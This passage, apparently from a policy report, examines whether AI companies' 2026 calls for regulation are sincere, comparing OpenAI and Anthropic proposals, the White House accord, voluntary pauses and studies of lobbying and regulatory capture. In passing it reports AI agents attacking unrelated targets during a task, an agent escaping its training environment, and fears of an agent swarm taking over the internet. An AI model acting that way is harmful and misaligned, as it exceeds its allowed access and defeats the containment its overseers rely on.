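However, CAISI could not stop a release. Khan (2026) points out in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary for the Institute for Security and Technology that borrows the framework's title, that a developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. Hypothetically, if developers released thirty models a year and CAISI had the staff to finish only twelve evaluations on time, the other eighteen models could legally reach the public without a completed evaluation.

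Khan's larger worry is that if preemption took effect at once, working state laws would disappear years before federal tests were ready. Congress can override state laws with one sentence, but there is no agreed way to measure loss of control or recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI. OpenAI wanted CAISI to develop the methods later, with the companies it would be testing.

Anthropic published its own legislative proposal eight days after OpenAI's. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compared frontier models to aircraft, which US regulators must certify as safe. A qualified third party would test every model above a computing threshold in four areas: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. If the tests revealed an unacceptable risk, the government could block or reverse the release.

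This is close to the licence that Altman proposed in 2023. Amodei said he had not asked for it sooner because nobody knew in 2023 and 2024 what form the dangers would take, so a law might have required useless tests and missed the real risks. Anthropic therefore supported transparency laws to gather evidence for stricter rules later. Amodei thought the evidence had now arrived, above all in the hacking ability of Anthropic's own model, Claude Mythos Preview.

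That explanation fits the record fairly well. Anthropic had told the White House in March 2025 that evidence of critical risks should lead to mandatory tests. A company that names its condition in advance, and then asks for more when it thinks the condition has been met, is easier to believe than one whose position changes with the party in power. But Anthropic itself judged whether the condition had been met.

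The table compares OpenAI's June framework with what Anthropic and Amodei proposed between June and November.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Large frontier developers, with no threshold given | Developers of models above a computing threshold |
| Who tests | CAISI before release; private auditors every year | A federal agency, or private bodies that the government authorises |
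| Who can block a model | Nobody | The government; from November, this includes training and internal use |
| Penalties | Liability for severe harms, with no blanket liability shield | No fines listed; obeying the law would not protect a company from lawsuits |
| State laws | Congress overrides them on the same risks | States can go further in most areas |

Both companies left the penalties vague, though every state law they had supported sets a maximum fine. Anthropic's proposals on the power to block and on state laws would restrict the company more than OpenAI's would. OpenAI had also changed its position on liability. As recently as that spring, it had supported the Illinois bill, which included a liability shield. Khan notes that the framework covers liability in a single principle, so Congress would have to decide what a company must do to avoid liability.

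### The employees' letter and the September essay

In July, 1,134 employees of AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to back an international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development. This could slow the signatories' own employers, and some signatories probably held shares that could lose value as a result. This report does not count the letter as a call for regulation because it did not come from a company or its leaders.

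Amodei took up the letter's title and theme on 12 September in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wrote that two things had convinced him. One was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly that summer because it was helping to build its successors. The other was OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked targets unrelated to their task. He worried that a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet within six to twelve months.

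Amodei proposed that outside evaluators work inside every frontier company with roughly the access of an employee, as bank supervisors sometimes do inside banks. They would check whether the company kept its safety promises, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models. Anthropic promised to admit such evaluators whatever its competitors did. To slow development, Amodei wanted companies in democratic countries to agree on limits and the United States to seek an understanding with China. He noted that some agreements between companies would be legally difficult without government help. Competition law is presumably part of the difficulty, since a pact among rivals to delay their products can look like a cartel.

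*AI leaders beg* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that Altman agreed within hours and that Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk backed the direction of the essay. Later that month, Altman told the UN Security Council that countries should adopt shared standards for frontier AI. These endorsements required very little of the three men. None is reported to have matched Anthropic's promise on evaluators that day, although they could have done so without waiting for a law or for each other.

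If the companies wanted binding limits, they could support bills in Congress. Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, who had proposed a licensing framework in 2023, were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill. Senator John Kennedy was about to introduce a bill requiring a "kill switch", and Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to ban superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. No vote was scheduled on any of the three proposals, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*.

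### The White House accord

On 29 September President Trump hosted technology executives at the White House and announced the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. In *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) list those who signed it with Trump: Amodei for Anthropic, Sundar Pichai for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia, and Musk for xAI. Brockman was then one of the largest donors to the campaign against strict AI rules.

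The accord contains four voluntary steps, which it calls "four layers of controls and auditing":

- The company sets up "robust internal controls".
- Internal auditors report on those controls.
- An "independent external auditor" assesses whether the controls work.
- A committee of the company's board reviews the reports from both sets of auditors.

Large companies already have their accounts checked this way, and it could be useful, because a board that reads an outside auditor's report can't easily claim later that it knew nothing. But a financial auditor checks the books against accounting standards that the company did not write. The accord sets no standard for a safe model, and each company designs the controls that its auditor will examine.

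The accord also has no penalties. Trump called it "morally binding" and suggested that about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise". The text leaves room for a law with the statement that "it may make sense to codify these steps" over time. Rugaber and colleagues observed that the companies were already taking some of the steps in some form or had promised to, which had also been true of the White House commitments of 2023.

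Meta's decision to sign suggests how little the accord demanded. In 2025 the company had refused to sign the EU's code of practice, which, unlike the accord, has a binding law behind it.

The signatories disagreed about what the accord meant. Amodei told reporters that it was only "a start", while David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said the companies were now "accepting responsibility" for safety (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Trump promised on the same day never to "stifle" the technology. If the accord persuaded members of Congress that the problem was under control, it may have done more harm than good. The experiments by Malhotra and colleagues suggest that this is a real danger, since voluntary programmes discouraged regulation most when the whole industry joined.

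A law was already unlikely. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026), published on the morning of the accord, reported that talks between the two parties had stalled and that it was unclear whether senators could introduce a joint bill before the November election. That week, Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, tried to pass an AI safety bill by unanimous consent, which lets the Senate skip its usual steps if no member objects, but a Republican objected, according to *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* (Belmore, 2026).

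There is little sign that the accord has changed anything. On 2 December, VandeHei and Allen wrote that there had been "no new laws, no real enforcement" in the eleven weeks since Amodei's September essay. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, but it had promised this more than two weeks before the accord.

### The statements of 30 November

Amodei's second essay and a joint statement by Altman and Brockman appeared within hours of each other on 30 November, the fourth anniversary of ChatGPT's release.

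Amodei's essay outlines a law with five parts. Companies would assess the risks each time they began training a new frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models, and embedded evaluators would become compulsory. The law would also set a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement and let the government control the pace of frontier development by blocking models. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, quotes most of the proposals in full.

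Letting the government block training and internal use goes well beyond the June proposal, which dealt with release. It responds to attacks that summer by unreleased models on other organisations. Amodei wanted a defined procedure for such decisions so that officials could not make them secretly or on a whim. This mattered particularly to Anthropic because it was still in conflict with the Pentagon.

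Under the speed limit, a company that finished a significantly more capable model would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve later models, and an agency could lengthen the wait. The company's researchers would keep using the previous model in the meantime.

Amodei also rejected the bargain that OpenAI had offered in June. He wanted federal law to be "a floor rather than a ceiling", with states free to go further in most areas, and he did not want compliance to protect companies from lawsuits. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, an often critical commentary, Mowshowitz (2026) agreed with him on both points. Mowshowitz lists three chip measures that Amodei endorsed by name, which would burden Anthropic's rivals by restricting what China can buy. Amodei offered principles for the rules that would bind Anthropic, but he did not offer a bill.

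Altman and Brockman made a more radical but much vaguer request in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, and wrote that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than lose control of the future to it. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved, but a company would have to prove that its safeguards were sufficient before passing each threshold.

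OpenAI suggested measuring progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, where lower is better. A model that on average gives the correct next word a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10. The measure has a practical advantage over the tests for dangerous abilities that Altman favoured in 2023, because developers can track it during training. But it measures danger only indirectly, because further training can make a model much better at hacking without making it much better at predicting ordinary text. Companies would also have to agree on which text to use.

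Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, pointed out that the statement does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check that companies respected it, or what would happen to one that didn't. The statement is also addressed mainly to other AI companies, whereas in 2023 Altman had at least told senators to create an agency that could take away a licence.

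Other companies joined in that week with even less detail. Hassabis endorsed a call by the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, for a global pact to keep humans in control of AI. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division, said there was "no path forward without regulation". Neither man proposed specific legal provisions.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic had made a stronger promise in its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, which committed the company to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures could not keep up. In early 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped that promise. It argued that if one careful company stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. Under the new version, it would consider a delay if it was leading AI development and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant.

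This is the collective action problem again, and the argument may be correct. But Anthropic already knew about its competitors when it made the promise in 2023, and the promise helped earn it a reputation for caution. A promise to pause matters most when the company has a lot to lose by pausing, and Anthropic withdrew its promise as that point approached. A few months later, it asked Congress for a law that would let the government stop any developer, including Anthropic. People who think the company was sincere can say that it wanted everyone to face a limit it could not bear alone, but in the meantime no limit applied to anyone.

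Amodei still rejects a general pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", arguing that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and that the benefits are great. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. This condition is much harder to meet than the one in the 2023 policy, and nobody outside the company can tell when it has been met.

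### Six weeks and fourteen days

Anthropic announced two voluntary steps on 30 November. It had postponed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long and expensive first stage, in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces Amodei's explanation that the company wanted time to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it does what its developers intend. He said no incident had prompted the delay.

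Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for research on more capable ones. *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026) cites Reuters as noting that this was far shorter than the 60 to 90 days Amodei wanted the law to require.

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic's lead was three months, a six-week delay could use up nearly half of it. His general claim to have given up revenue for the company's mission lacked this kind of evidence, with specific dates.

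The six-week delay looks much smaller as a safety measure. Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, estimates that it will push back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks the model behind this figure slightly underestimates the delay. Anthropic's research continues during the six weeks, and research affects his forecast more than the date of one training run does. He expects the 14-day wait to have a larger effect if Anthropic keeps it up, delaying the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and that of nearly all office work by about four.

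Even the legal version would provide far less than the "extra year or two" for safety work that Amodei hoped for in his September essay. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) bases its estimate on the AI Futures Project's model, which gives a delay of 37 days for the 14-day version. The delay is short because researchers can keep using the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. All of these figures depend on one group's model of a process that nobody has yet observed, so the ranking of the measures is more trustworthy than the number of days.

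A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic might have just finished pretraining other models and would have been busy with later stages of training anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose a fake pause. The embedded evaluators could settle the question if Anthropic let them publish what they saw.

Investors do not seem to have expected the delay to hurt Anthropic. Its shares rose about 8 percent to $98.85 in early trading after the announcement, according to Parekh. One morning's price is weak evidence, and some buyers may have thought that caution would prevent an expensive accident. Still, a company's share price would normally fall if it gave up a large part of its lead.

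### Pauses, products and share sales

OpenAI says it paused the training and testing of its most capable models in September, "at a real competitive cost", after an AI agent escaped from its closed training environment. It also halted the rollout of a new model on 28 September over safety concerns. Altman told CNBC the next day that the company was "pacing" itself and sometimes chose not to train a model at all, as Rugaber and colleagues reported.

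These pauses were probably expensive. But OpenAI stopped because something had gone wrong, and a company that cared only about lawsuits and its reputation might have done the same. On the day of the accord, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. The story came out while Altman was on stage presenting products meant to make AI more independent.

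Neither company stopped selling, and both released new models that autumn, as did Google and Meta. VandeHei and Allen cite an Axios report that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic believed their companies' most powerful internal models could no longer be released safely, and that some wanted to stop training new ones. Amodei confirmed part of this, saying that Anthropic had recently pushed back its release schedule. Landymore's *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (2026) sarcastically pointed out that Altman was in a position to do something about it.

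The joke is a little unfair because, as the payoff table at the start shows, a company can keep going and still sincerely ask for a rule that would stop everybody. The joke is fairer when applied to the parts of these proposals that a company could carry out alone without giving up much.

The companies were also raising large sums. Anthropic sold shares to the public in November at $83 each. Lotz (2026) noted in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the second essay appeared less than two weeks after trading began. In its leaked prospectus, Anthropic described a path to a value of more than $2 trillion and warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Altman said OpenAI would delay its own offering until it could "make confident safety decisions". According to Basu, OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private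 investors at the same time.

Investors can sue a company that hides a serious risk from them, which makes a warning in a prospectus harder to dismiss than one in an essay. It also leads lawyers to include every risk they can think of, so the passage is weak evidence of what worries Anthropic's executives. The share sale matters more because it gives Anthropic public shareholders, who may object if it gives up revenue. Whether the company makes another delay under that pressure will be a better test than the first delay was.

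### Sacks's charge of regulatory capture

Sacks answered Amodei's second essay on the day it appeared. According to VandeHei and Allen, he called the plan "regulatory capture" because its costs are fixed, so "big labs can absorb" them, particularly if they sell only one family of models. This reasoning is similar to Stigler's and to Hviid and Olczak's. Sacks added that the plan could not work for the many small custom models that businesses were building for themselves.

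The economic argument is correct, because if every firm that adapted a model had to pay for outside tests and embedded evaluators, many would give up and buy from Anthropic or OpenAI instead.

But Anthropic's June proposal covered only models above a computing threshold, and the second essay is about frontier companies. The three state laws that Anthropic supported also exempt smaller developers. A business that adapts a small model to sort its invoices would be far below such a threshold. Sacks's objection therefore applies to a law without an exemption, which Amodei did not propose. It would be a good objection if Congress set the threshold too low or treated every adapted copy of a frontier model as a new model. SB 1047 addressed the second problem by exempting cheap adaptations.

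A threshold does not remove the problem for a start-up that wants to compete at the top. Khan described the audits and evaluations in OpenAI's framework as "a tollbooth" that a company reaches when it crosses into the frontier tier. How much the expense matters depends on the cost of training. If training a frontier model costs a billion dollars, $20 million of testing adds 2 percent, which is unlikely to stop a company from trying. Delay could hurt a newcomer more, because an established company has other products to sell while it waits for the tests.

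The waiting period is difficult to explain as an attempt to raise rivals' costs. It would apply to models with significantly greater capabilities, so it would delay whichever company was ahead the most. A competitor that was catching up could keep using its own weaker models without waiting. If Anthropic is ahead, as Karpf thought in September, it was asking Congress to slow its own progress. The power to block training is more ambiguous, because a government that used it against every company would preserve their current ranking, which suits the leader.

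VandeHei and Allen report a different reply to Sacks, that small models can be dangerous too, especially those that anyone can download and strip of their safeguards. The concern is reasonable, but it undermines the defence that the rules would spare small firms. Anyone who wants the law to cover small models has to either accept some of the drawbacks Sacks describes or place the duties on the large company that trained the original model.

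Sacks also had nothing comparable to offer. He had welcomed the accord as proof that the companies were taking responsibility, but its outside audits and board committees are also fixed costs. Small firms can ignore these measures because they are voluntary, but large firms can ignore them too.

### Are these requests costlier than the earlier ones?

These requests would restrict the companies much more than the earlier ones if Congress granted them. In 2018 Microsoft asked for a law that would mainly burden the police and other buyers, and it was already willing to provide the tests that the law would require of vendors. In 2023 Altman asked for a licence that would apply only to future systems. Amodei's November plan would cover models that Anthropic is training now, and would let officials block even internal use. The waiting period would keep Anthropic from using its best research tool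 for two or three months at a time.

OpenAI's requests are harder to rank. The June framework would burden it more than anything it proposed in 2025, but less than the 2023 licence, because CAISI could not block a release. OpenAI would also get preemption in return. A real limit on superintelligence could prevent most of the growth its investors are paying for. But until that limit is defined numerically, OpenAI can accept it in principle and object to every specific proposal.

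The expected cost of asking for a law also depends on how likely it is to pass. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a law would cost a company $10 billion and has a 1 percent chance of passing. Asking for it then costs $100 million on average, which the company might happily pay for a good reputation. At a 30 percent chance, the same request costs $3 billion. In June and September the White House opposed binding rules and Republicans controlled Congress, so companies risked little by asking for strict ones. By 30 November the Democrats had won both houses, which made a strict law more likely, though it would still need Trump's signature. Amodei asked for more after the election than before it, which counts in his favour, though it would count for more if he had named a bill.

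These companies could do some of what they want the law to require without waiting for a law. Anthropic could wait 60 days instead of 14. OpenAI could publish a perplexity score at which it will stop and ask outsiders to inspect its safeguards before it continues. Either could sign a contract giving an outside evaluator a veto over its next release, which would apply the central power in Anthropic's proposed law to that company alone. Each step would carry commercial risk, and a company might reasonably refuse the longest delays while its competitors carried on. But Anthropic's evaluators can only inspect and report, OpenAI's limit has no number, and no company has offered to let anyone else stop it.

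## Studies that compare what companies say with what they lobby for

Most of the cases so far are ones that journalists or campaigners thought worth investigating, so they may make companies look worse than they usually are. Researchers have tried to look more broadly by interviewing people who watch the lobbying, tallying positions on bills, and counting news reports and official comments. Comparing a company's public statement with its lobbying on the same rule is hard because companies seldom disclose what they ask for in private.

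### Interviews about influence

*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, by Wei, Ezell and colleagues, examines how AI companies influence American policy and whether the result could amount to regulatory capture. The researchers held 17 interviews in January and February 2024. The interviewees included a current and a former congressional staffer, academics, and staff of think tanks and advocacy groups, four of them in Europe or Britain. The researchers did not contact anyone who worked for a developer of general-purpose AI.

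The interviewers showed people a list of possible channels of influence and asked which mattered most in AI policy.

| Channel | Interviews, out of 17 |
|---|---|
| Steering which problems and solutions policymakers discuss | 15 |
| Lobbying, private meetings and social events | 13 |
| Funding and shaping academic research | 10 |
| Managing information, usually by withholding it | 9 |
| The prestige of executives and engineers | 7 |
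| Influencing the media | 7 |
| Donations and gifts | 4 |
| Flooding officials with more information than they can assess | 1 |

Most interviewees worried that companies would get weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using regulation to affect competition, and two of those doubted it was happening. One said developers had no market to protect because their products were not yet a commercial success, which is no longer true of OpenAI or Anthropic. The other said barriers to entry meant little "when we're talking about billion-dollar training runs". *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) similarly argues that technology firms have been "remarkably unlikely" to lobby for such barriers in recent decades. That is a general impression, not a count, but it fits the requests by Google and OpenAI to spare small developers.

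Interviewees disagreed about why a company would ask for rules. One thought some companies did put public safety first. Another thought some support was genuine but could be co-opted by more self-interested companies. A third said a company could gain politically by backing a rule while a competitor was doing something unpopular. The former congressional staffer suspected large companies wanted to turn their existing practices into law so that competitors would have to spend money to catch up. The positions on state AI bills fit that last explanation best, but each explanation was one person's opinion.

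Wei and colleagues also state that many companies that support AI regulation in public are much less supportive in private. They base this on two news reports rather than their interviews, and one of the reports appears to be TIME's story about OpenAI's 2022 white paper on the EU's AI Act. They interviewed a small, non-random sample of people outside the companies, before any of the six state bills came to a vote and when American rules on advanced AI were still mostly hypothetical.

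### Scorecards of companies' positions

In 2025, the Future of Life Institute compared what seven developers had done about the EU's AI Act, state bills and federal preemption. It found no public information for nine of the 21 combinations of company and subject, including all six for the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Zhipu. Its only evidence that Google and Meta opposed New York's RAISE Act is statements by groups they belong to or have ties with, and those statements may not reflect each member's view.

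A tally also depends on how researchers interpret each letter. According to the institute's comparison, OpenAI argued that SB 1047's provisions on outside evaluations and incident reports would hinder innovation. OpenAI's letter to Senator Wiener barely discussed those provisions, though the company may have criticised them elsewhere.

Careful readers can disagree about what position a short text takes. The institute recorded Dario Amodei's letter to Governor Newsom about SB 1047 as cautious support. *AI companies policy advocacy Sep 2025* (2025), a LessWrong post, recorded Anthropic as neutral. The post argues that someone who thinks a bill is only slightly better than nothing may reasonably prefer to wait for a better one. It also lists OpenAI as an opponent of SB 53, although OpenAI had asked only for another way to comply. A study that scored every company as for or against a bill would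 get different results depending on who did the scoring.

The post's author has the impression that companies are "even more anti-regulation in private than in public". That may be right, but the post uses only public information, so it can't support the claim.

For the Future of Life Institute's broader *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence gathered up to 3 June 2026. The index concluded that "safety rhetoric outpaces revealed behavior" at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI, where leaders' reassuring statements did not match the companies' commercial conduct or positions on legislation. It also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally if their models became too dangerous.

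The grades provide little information about lobbying. Only one of the 37 indicators covers a company's engagement with safety regulation, and it is one of ten in the information-sharing group. OpenAI and Google DeepMind each earned their best grade, a B-minus, in that group, presumably for what they publish.

The index also comes from an organisation that campaigns for stricter rules. One of the seven reviewers, Sneha Revanur, leads Encode, which helped sponsor SB 53 and received a subpoena from OpenAI. She has relevant expertise but also a conflict of interest, and readers can't check whether removing her grades would change the result because the institute keeps individual grades confidential.

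*Do AI Chatbot Firms Practice What They Preach?* (Moreno and Aaronson, 2025) compared four chatbot companies' principles with their websites, their technical documents and their chatbots' own answers, and found large gaps. Terms related to responsible AI made up 0.004 percent of the words in three companies' technical documents, according to George Washington University's *Researchers Find Major Gaps Between AI Company Rhetoric and Responsible AI Reality*. The word count is weak evidence about conduct, because an engineer can describe a safety test in detail without using the word "responsible". A chatbot's vague answer about fairness also reveals little about how its developer trained it. Like Wang and colleagues' scoring of the 2023 White House commitments, the study compares promises with what companies published, not with what they lobbied for.

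### Counting news reports and official comments

Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture*, looked for signs of capture in 100 news articles. They listed 27 mechanisms, from lobbying to bribery, and counted 249 instances. Two researchers read each article separately. They chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles and entirely different ones for 35. They settled their differences by discussion and dropped any label they could not agree on, so the total depends a good deal on those discussions.

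They found that companies or officials often justified these practices by saying that regulation stifles innovation (16 of the articles) or by complaining of red tape (15). A company can make either argument while still calling for regulation in general, by objecting that each actual rule is a burden.

Birhane and colleagues think governments should treat capture as an emergency, while most of the people Wei and colleagues interviewed did not think American AI policy had been captured. The studies are two years apart, and they also define capture differently. Wei and colleagues count it only if companies' influence on policymakers produces a policy that harms the public. Some of the most common mechanisms in the news articles involve companies ignoring or misreading existing law, for example on copyright. That may be worse than lobbying, but a company can break a law without having influenced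 it.

Comments submitted to regulators give a more complete record than news reports. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, studied 2,664 comments sent to ten US federal agencies on 40 proposed rules and requests for information about AI. They used a language model to extract every source the comments cited. Among comments of equal length, those from businesses cited less evidence than others, while those from universities, governments and civil society groups cited more research and law.

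This counts against the fear that companies win by overwhelming officials with technical detail. It fits the interviews, in which only one person mentioned flooding officials with information and nine mentioned managing it, usually by withholding it. A company that doesn't want to share what it knows will probably cite little.

The study does not record whether a commenter wanted stricter or looser rules, so it can't show whether a company contradicted itself. It also counts trade associations separately from businesses, although companies do some of their lobbying through them. Tran and colleagues caution that a match between a request and a rule does not prove regulatory capture. They cite a study by Love of 854 federal rules, in which about two thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text.

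### Ethics principles as a way to avoid law

Some scholars argue that companies publish ethical principles partly to avoid legislation, a practice that critics call ethics washing. Ben Wagner warned in 2018 that companies could treat ethics as an easy alternative to regulation. Rodrigo Ochigame, who had worked at the MIT Media Lab, argued in The Intercept in 2019 that technology companies promoted "ethical AI" to head off legally enforceable limits. In 2020 the legal scholar Elettra Bietti criticised both ethics washing and the opposite mistake of dismissing all ethical work as a smokescreen.

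These are mostly arguments. Ochigame had first-hand experience of only one institution, and none of the three measured how often principles delay or replace a law. Birhane and colleagues do include ethics washing among their mechanisms, but they define it as posing as a guardian of ethics or safety "without meaningful actions", so anyone applying the definition has to decide which actions are meaningful. Google's 2018 principles would be hard to classify, because the company kept its limit on facial recognition but dropped the one on weapons.

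The tobacco industry provides direct evidence of intent. *Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress* describes a planning document written in 1989 for a large British tobacco company. It showed that cigarette makers knew their voluntary agreements on marketing and pack labels did not work, but promoted them to prevent binding rules and gain credibility with governments. The experiments by Malhotra and colleagues suggest that such a strategy can succeed. Nobody has published a comparable document from an AI company, so the charge against AI companies still depends on inference from their actions.

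### When companies support climate rules

Political scientists have also studied why some oil, car and power companies ask for limits on carbon. In *Oppose, Support, or Hedge?*, Meckling (2015) argues that a company's strategy depends on whether a rule would help or hurt it financially and how much pressure for regulation it perceives.

| | Little pressure for rules | Strong pressure for rules |
|---|---|---|
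| The company would lose | Opposes | Hedges |
| The company would gain | Stays out | Supports |

A company that hedges would prefer no rule but expects one, so it joins the negotiations to make the rule cheaper to comply with. OpenAI's switch from supporting an Illinois bill with a liability shield to supporting a stricter one looks like hedging. But because the hedging model depends on the pressure a company perceives, it can explain almost any change of position afterwards. The model would be more convincing if someone measured that pressure first and used it to predict what each company would do.

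Kennard argues in *The Enemy of My Enemy* that companies support climate rules that cost their competitors more. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a carbon tax raises production costs by $20 per megawatt-hour for a fairly clean power company and $45 for a dirty one. If the price of electricity rises by $40, the clean company gains $20 per megawatt-hour and the dirty one loses $5. If cheap imports from an untaxed country hold the price rise to $15, the clean company also loses $5 and no longer has a financial reason to support the tax. AI companies that want American rules also face foreign competitors, which may be why so many of them mention China.

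A company that profits from a rule may also believe in it. Both motives lead to the same lobbying, so finding that companies with low costs tend to support climate rules would not separate them. Support for a rule is better evidence of belief when the rule would leave the company worse off than its competitors. The waiting period that Amodei proposed in November 2026 may be such a rule, since it would delay the leading developer most.

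A company can also support regulation more than its public position suggests. *Breaking ranks* describes "strategic opposition", in which a company opposes an environmental policy because of pressure from other members of its business coalition. If that happens in AI, some companies may be willing to accept safety bills that their trade groups fight.

This climate research identifies conditions under which supporting a rule makes commercial sense, and those conditions are common enough that a company's support isn't surprising by itself. None of the research measures how often such support is genuine.

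### What Philip Morris wrote in private

Philip Morris, the maker of Marlboro, is the closest precedent for an AI company that asks for regulation. It broke with its main competitors to support the 2009 law that gave the Food and Drug Administration authority over tobacco. The competitors nicknamed the bill the "Marlboro Monopoly Act" because limits on advertising would help the best-known brand. Lawsuits made millions of pages of the industry's internal papers public, so researchers can compare what the company said publicly with what its staff wrote internally.

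In 1999, while the tobacco industry was publicly resisting regulation and fighting the FDA in court, Philip Morris was preparing to live with regulation. *Tobacco Company Efforts to Influence the Food and Drug Administration-Commissioned Institute of Medicine Report* describes an internal company presentation from that year that tracked possible regulation around the world. The presentation suggested that it would be "desirable to work with regulators" on unsettled scientific questions.

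Other studies show less cooperative behaviour. *Hiding in the Shadows* describes how, when Massachusetts wanted cigarette makers to disclose their ingredients, Philip Morris opposed the rules through trade associations and businesses in other industries. The company polled the public to find out which industries would make the most effective allies. In *It doesn’t seem to make sense for a company that sells cigarettes*, McDaniel, Lown and Malone (2017) read company documents from 1998 to 2005 and found that concern about regulation motivated Philip Morris's funding of programmes to help young people stop smoking.

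The law that Philip Morris supported had real force, but it also included provisions a cigarette maker would want. *Compromise or Capitulation?* criticises it for stopping states from setting their own product standards and most labelling rules. States had used their powers to require cigarettes less likely to start fires, while the industry blocked federal action on the problem. The law also gave companies grounds to sue by requiring officials to consider, before issuing a rule, whether it was technically achievable and whether it would create demand for smuggled cigarettes.

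Philip Morris did want this law, partly because its terms served the company's interests. OpenAI's June 2026 framework similarly would impose federal duties and override state laws on the same risks. This similarity doesn't show that OpenAI shares Philip Morris's motives, but it is a good reason to read the preemption clause before giving a company credit for its support.

### Missing records and selected cases

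*Public versus internal conceptions of addiction* (Elias, Hendlin and Ling, 2018) compares Philip Morris's secret internal papers with its public statements from around 2000, when it admitted that nicotine was addictive. Such a comparison is the best way to find out a company's motive, but researchers can seldom make one for AI companies. The closest substitutes are documents released under freedom-of-information laws, such as OpenAI's 2022 white paper. But a company writes a white paper to persuade officials, so it may conceal as much there as in a press release.

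Public Citizen's *Generative Influence* counted more than 3,500 federal lobbyists who reported working on AI, data centres or autonomous vehicles in 2025, but the disclosure filings leave out what the lobbyists asked for. Some of Wei and colleagues' interviewees described dinners and other social events where companies make their case to policymakers, and these may leave no public record.

The tobacco papers also come from an industry that denied for decades that its product was addictive. Courts forced those companies to hand over documents, and no one has comparable files from hundreds of ordinary companies that asked for regulation and then accepted it. Some work on AI openly selects its cases. *Artificial Guarantees*, for example, by the campaign group ControlAI, collects inconsistent statements and broken promises by AI companies. It can show that a particular company broke a promise,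 but without a list of the promises companies kept, nobody can calculate how often they break them.

Birhane and colleagues' two samples show how much the choice of articles can affect the result. Lobbying appeared in 40 percent of the 25 articles that researchers had shared with one another, but in only 3 percent of the 75 that came from a systematic search of Reuters. The lower figure isn't the true rate either, because private lobbying seldom makes the daily news. A fairer study would list every company that called for regulation in a given year, define support in advance, and track what each company did on every relevant bill.
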